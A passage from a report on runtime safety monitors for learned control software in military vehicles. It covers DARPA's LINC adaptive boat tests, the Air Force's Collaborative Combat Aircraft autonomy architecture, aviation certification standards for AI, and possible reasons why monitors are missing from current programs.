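DARPA's Learning Introspective Control (LINC) program deals with vehicles that change after they are designed. In DARPA's August 2021 launch statement, program manager John-Francis Mergen said the original designers often could not have anticipated later modifications. For example, a truck with a new radar dish on its roof may tip over in a turn that used to be safe.

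The invitation to bidders, DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), describes a cycle that runs throughout operation:

1. The software learns a model of how the vehicle responds to commands.
2. It compares the vehicle's measured behaviour with the model.
3. It determines whether any difference threatens stability or control.
4. If so, it changes the control law, which is the rule that turns measurements into commands.

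Steps 2 and 3 amount to a runtime monitor similar to those HRL derived from physical models. But an Assured Autonomy monitor usually hands control to a fixed backup, while a LINC vehicle adapts and keeps operating, which could reduce the interruptions DARPA complained about in its ANSR invitation.

Because the model keeps changing, engineers can't verify it once and then rely on it. If a sensor fails gradually, the software may learn to treat the false readings as the vehicle's normal behaviour. DARPA warned of a related danger, that a controller that adapts to a sensor fault can damage the vehicle.

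DARPA offered up to $24 million for this part of LINC over three phases, slightly less than it had requested for Assured Autonomy in fiscal 2020 alone. It planned to run the first tests with a small Army ground robot on a course with slopes of up to 30% and several kinds of surface. Teams would learn the course details only shortly before each exercise, so they could not tune their software to it.

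The most detailed public results come from Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, working with two MIT laboratories. ASDNews' *Aurora's Adaptive Control Architecture Demos Success* (2024) describes their early boat tests as part of a preparatory project for LINC. The task was underway replenishment, in which two ships sail side by side while one supplies the other. Aurora Flight Sciences (2024) then reported moving from 1.5 m boats to a 5 m boat for the program's next phase.

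Mahesh and colleagues at Aurora and MIT describe a monitor for the same kind of boat and task. The software estimates how far the boat's recent motion has departed from a reference model, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then predicts a region of possible positions, as Vanderbilt's reachability monitor does, and checks that region against the shore and other vessels.

A monitor that estimates the current from recent data can avoid some alarms that a fixed worst case would raise. Suppose a boat is 4 m from a ship, and recent data show a current pushing it towards the ship at 0.15 to 0.25 m/s. If the controller did nothing, the boat would drift at most 2.5 m in ten seconds, so the monitor reports that it is safe. A monitor that assumed currents of up to 0.5 m/s would predict up to 5 m of drift and raise an alarm. But if the current suddenly rises to 0.5 m/s, the boat could hit the ship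 in eight seconds, and the first monitor helps only if it updates its estimate in time to prevent a collision.

In the river tests, the monitor adapted to thruster failures and to added drag. The measured improvement was in the controller, whose position errors were 45% to 81% smaller than a conventional controller's. The controller uses model reference adaptive control, which DARPA had criticized in its invitation for adapting slowly and ignoring sensor faults. The separate monitor addresses part of that criticism because it can show a supervisor when a disturbance is too large for the controller to overcome.

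Aurora Flight Sciences held a larger demonstration in late 2025. One boat had to keep its position beside another despite wind, thruster failures and simulated suction between the hulls. Unmanned Systems Technology also reports the recovery time for the assisted mode.

| Control | Time in the safe zone | Time outside it, per hour | Reduction in recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator alone | 63% | 22 minutes | – |
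| Human operator with AI assistance | 82% | 11 minutes | 34% |
| AI control within settings chosen by the operator | 94% | 4 minutes | 61% |

This is a large improvement, although Aurora doesn't report the number of runs or operators. The figures measure how well the boat held its position, not how often the software correctly detected a hazard. Even in the best mode, the boat was outside the safe zone 6% of the time, so a monitor that warns of a collision would still be useful.

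Other teams built different versions. *Learning Introspective Control* describes a design that uses a change-point detector to identify when the boat's behaviour has shifted and the software must relearn its model, and a separate reachability analysis to monitor safety. Purdue University's *Purdue and Saab collaborate on autonomous marine vehicles* describes another project in the program, with a naval manufacturer as partner. LINC shares several ideas with Assured Autonomy, but these accounts do not describe it as a continuation.

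### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy in combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, is the obvious place to look for a monitor in current acquisition. In June 2026 the service awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44. The service's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Six companies won contracts for the software, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

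The program divides the software in two. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, describes flight autonomy as the basic, safety-critical software that "makes sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". Mission autonomy decides what the aircraft does as a weapon. A command passes through them in this order:

1. A human operator gives the aircraft a task.
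2. The mission autonomy software, acting as the pilot, chooses a manoeuvre.
3. The software sends the command through a standard interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).
4. The flight autonomy software moves the controls and keeps the aircraft stable.

The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, while another company can supply the mission autonomy. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) lists fewer airworthiness consequences as one benefit of this separation, since updating the mission software should leave the flight software unchanged. In February 2026, Anduril's aircraft switched in flight from Shield AI's Hivemind software to Anduril's own.

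This resembles the Simplex architecture in that engineers can replace the complex software without reverifying the safety-critical part. But separating the two does not by itself provide a monitor or a backup controller.

For example, a command to turn 30° to the left may be well within an aircraft's limits on speed and load but still lead to a collision with the fighter beside it. The flight software could prevent this only if it had the fighter's position and checked the command against it. In its public descriptions, the Air Force does not say whether the software does this. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is developing tactics for the aircraft, told the magazine that the AI pilots must first learn to stay in their own space and avoid other aircraft. This suggests that the mission software is responsible for at least some collision avoidance.

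The question has become more pressing as the flights have grown more complex. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had flown several of the aircraft together and carried out tactics for long-range air combat. A month earlier, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026), about a competing aircraft, reported an Air Force goal of 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

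None of the Air Force's slides and releases on the program describes a monitor on a learned component, and neither does Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the public introduction to the interface. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Air Force made the technical standard itself available to industry in July 2026. A requirement for a monitor would most likely appear in that standard or in the contracts. The public accounts also do not specify which parts of the mission software were trained, so it is unclear how much of it meets DARPA's definition of a learned component.

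Collins Aerospace built run-time assurance for Assured Autonomy and also supplies Sidekick, one of the competing programs. That overlap is not evidence that Sidekick contains the earlier monitors. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* quotes a Collins executive on Sidekick's rapid integration and range of combat behaviours, but does not mention run-time assurance.

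The Air Force has publicly described building trust in the software mostly through experience. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) describes a plan for repeated flights in which pilots see the aircraft behave predictably. Jensen also wants pilots to ask the software after each flight why it acted as it did. Both practices would help find common faults, but neither intervenes during a flight.

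Cantwell described the program's status in early 2026 as "flying now but not yet fielded". In September, Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reported plans to include the aircraft in a military exercise. In Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*, an Anduril executive said he expected an operational capability by the end of the decade.

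### Rules that would let a monitor count as evidence

A monitor can support a safety case only if the authority that approves the vehicle accepts it as evidence. US military aircraft go through their own airworthiness process, with criteria such as those in the standard MIL-STD-516. In *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics task force led by Kerianne Hobbs and Wes Ryan writes that existing processes largely assess how systems fail and what happens as a result. They also rely on traceability, which the task force warns may be impossible for an AI model.

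*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, co-written by an Army Research Laboratory researcher, sorts assurance methods by the stage at which a military program would use them. It places techniques that measure a finished system in test and evaluation, before the military accepts the system, and places monitoring mostly in operation and maintenance. A buyer who follows this division may leave the monitor until after acceptance. To include it in test and evaluation, testers would have to measure the monitor's misses and false alarms along with the vehicle's performance. Figures for both misses and false alarms have been published for few of the monitors in the table above.

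The same paper credits Assured Autonomy with advancing runtime monitoring but argues that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out how the methods fit into ordinary systems engineering. It also notes that no framework exists for comparing how thorough or effective the techniques are. A program manager who wanted to require a monitor would therefore have little guidance on which one to choose or how good it must be.

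In civil aviation, ASTM's run-time assurance standard covers the safeguards around a learned component. The main effort on the component itself is a joint document by SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 (formerly AS6983) by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The committee began with SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which analyzes why engineers cannot rely on existing standards to certify AI.

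ARP6983 / ED-324 has missed its publication target of June 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set that target and reported about 1,800 comments from a ballot that ended in April 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments in August 2025. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

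Its first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. TaxiNet could qualify if engineers assigned it to level C or lower. The issue will exclude Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and any aircraft controller that adapts during flight, as LINC's controllers do on boats. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, and EUROCAE expects an analysis of that gap by mid-2027.

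The draft also treats evidence differently from DARPA. The committee regards a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, whereas continual assurance allows that judgement to be revised during operation. Engineers could still use a monitor under the draft, but they would have to justify it through the existing standards for whole systems, which the committee chose to leave unchanged.

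Level C may still be enough to make a monitor useful, since Fenn and colleagues expect at least that level from a network paired with a level A monitor and backup. The new standard could let engineers show that a network meets level C, but it would not satisfy their other condition, that the monitor detect every network failure.

European guidance has also concentrated on the learning process. EASA published draft guidance for comment in February 2023, and Cofer used it to outline the steps from training data to a verified model. He listed run-time assurance and SCOD, Stanford's method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, among eight tools that could help. He suggested starting with functions whose failure has only minor consequences and testing their networks as black boxes, which would leave the functions that most need a monitor for later.

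### Four explanations for the gap

One explanation is that the monitors are not good enough. DARPA complained about frequent fallback, an image monitor performed close to chance in fog, and the TaxiNet monitor would almost certainly stop a long run. This explanation fits camera monitors best and fits less well where a vehicle can measure its position reliably, since Auto GCAS has worked in service for years. It also does not explain why the Air Force is buying AI software for combat aircraft without publicly mentioning any monitors.

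The missing certification route is a convincing explanation for airliners, where regulators tolerate very little risk. It is weaker for military aircraft, because the armed forces approve their own aircraft and can accept risks that a civil regulator would not. Learned agents flew the X-62A years before the civil standard was due. Still, the lack of an agreed method makes a monitor harder to specify in a contract. The AIAA task force also notes that teams often develop autonomy separately from the aircraft and have to certify it afterwards.

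It may also be that nobody has required a monitor. The Air Force's announcement of the CCA contracts emphasizes schedule, cost, compliance with A-GRA and combat performance, and part of each software supplier's fee depends on feedback from operators. A supplier has little reason to add a monitor that interrupts missions unless the contract asks for it. Military priorities can also weaken the case for a monitor. The AIAA task force points out that commanders may accept the loss of an uncrewed vehicle if the mission succeeds, or prefer its destruction to its capture. Always sending the aircraft home could then be the wrong response, even to a correct alarm. This explanation remains uncertain because a press release is a poor guide to a contract's technical requirements.

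Monitors may already be in use in classified programs. Sidekick flew on several aircraft while its development was secret, according to a Collins representative quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The new combat aircraft's flight software could contain a monitor that the manufacturers have no reason to publicize. Secrecy makes the lack of public evidence less informative, but it is not evidence that such a monitor exists.
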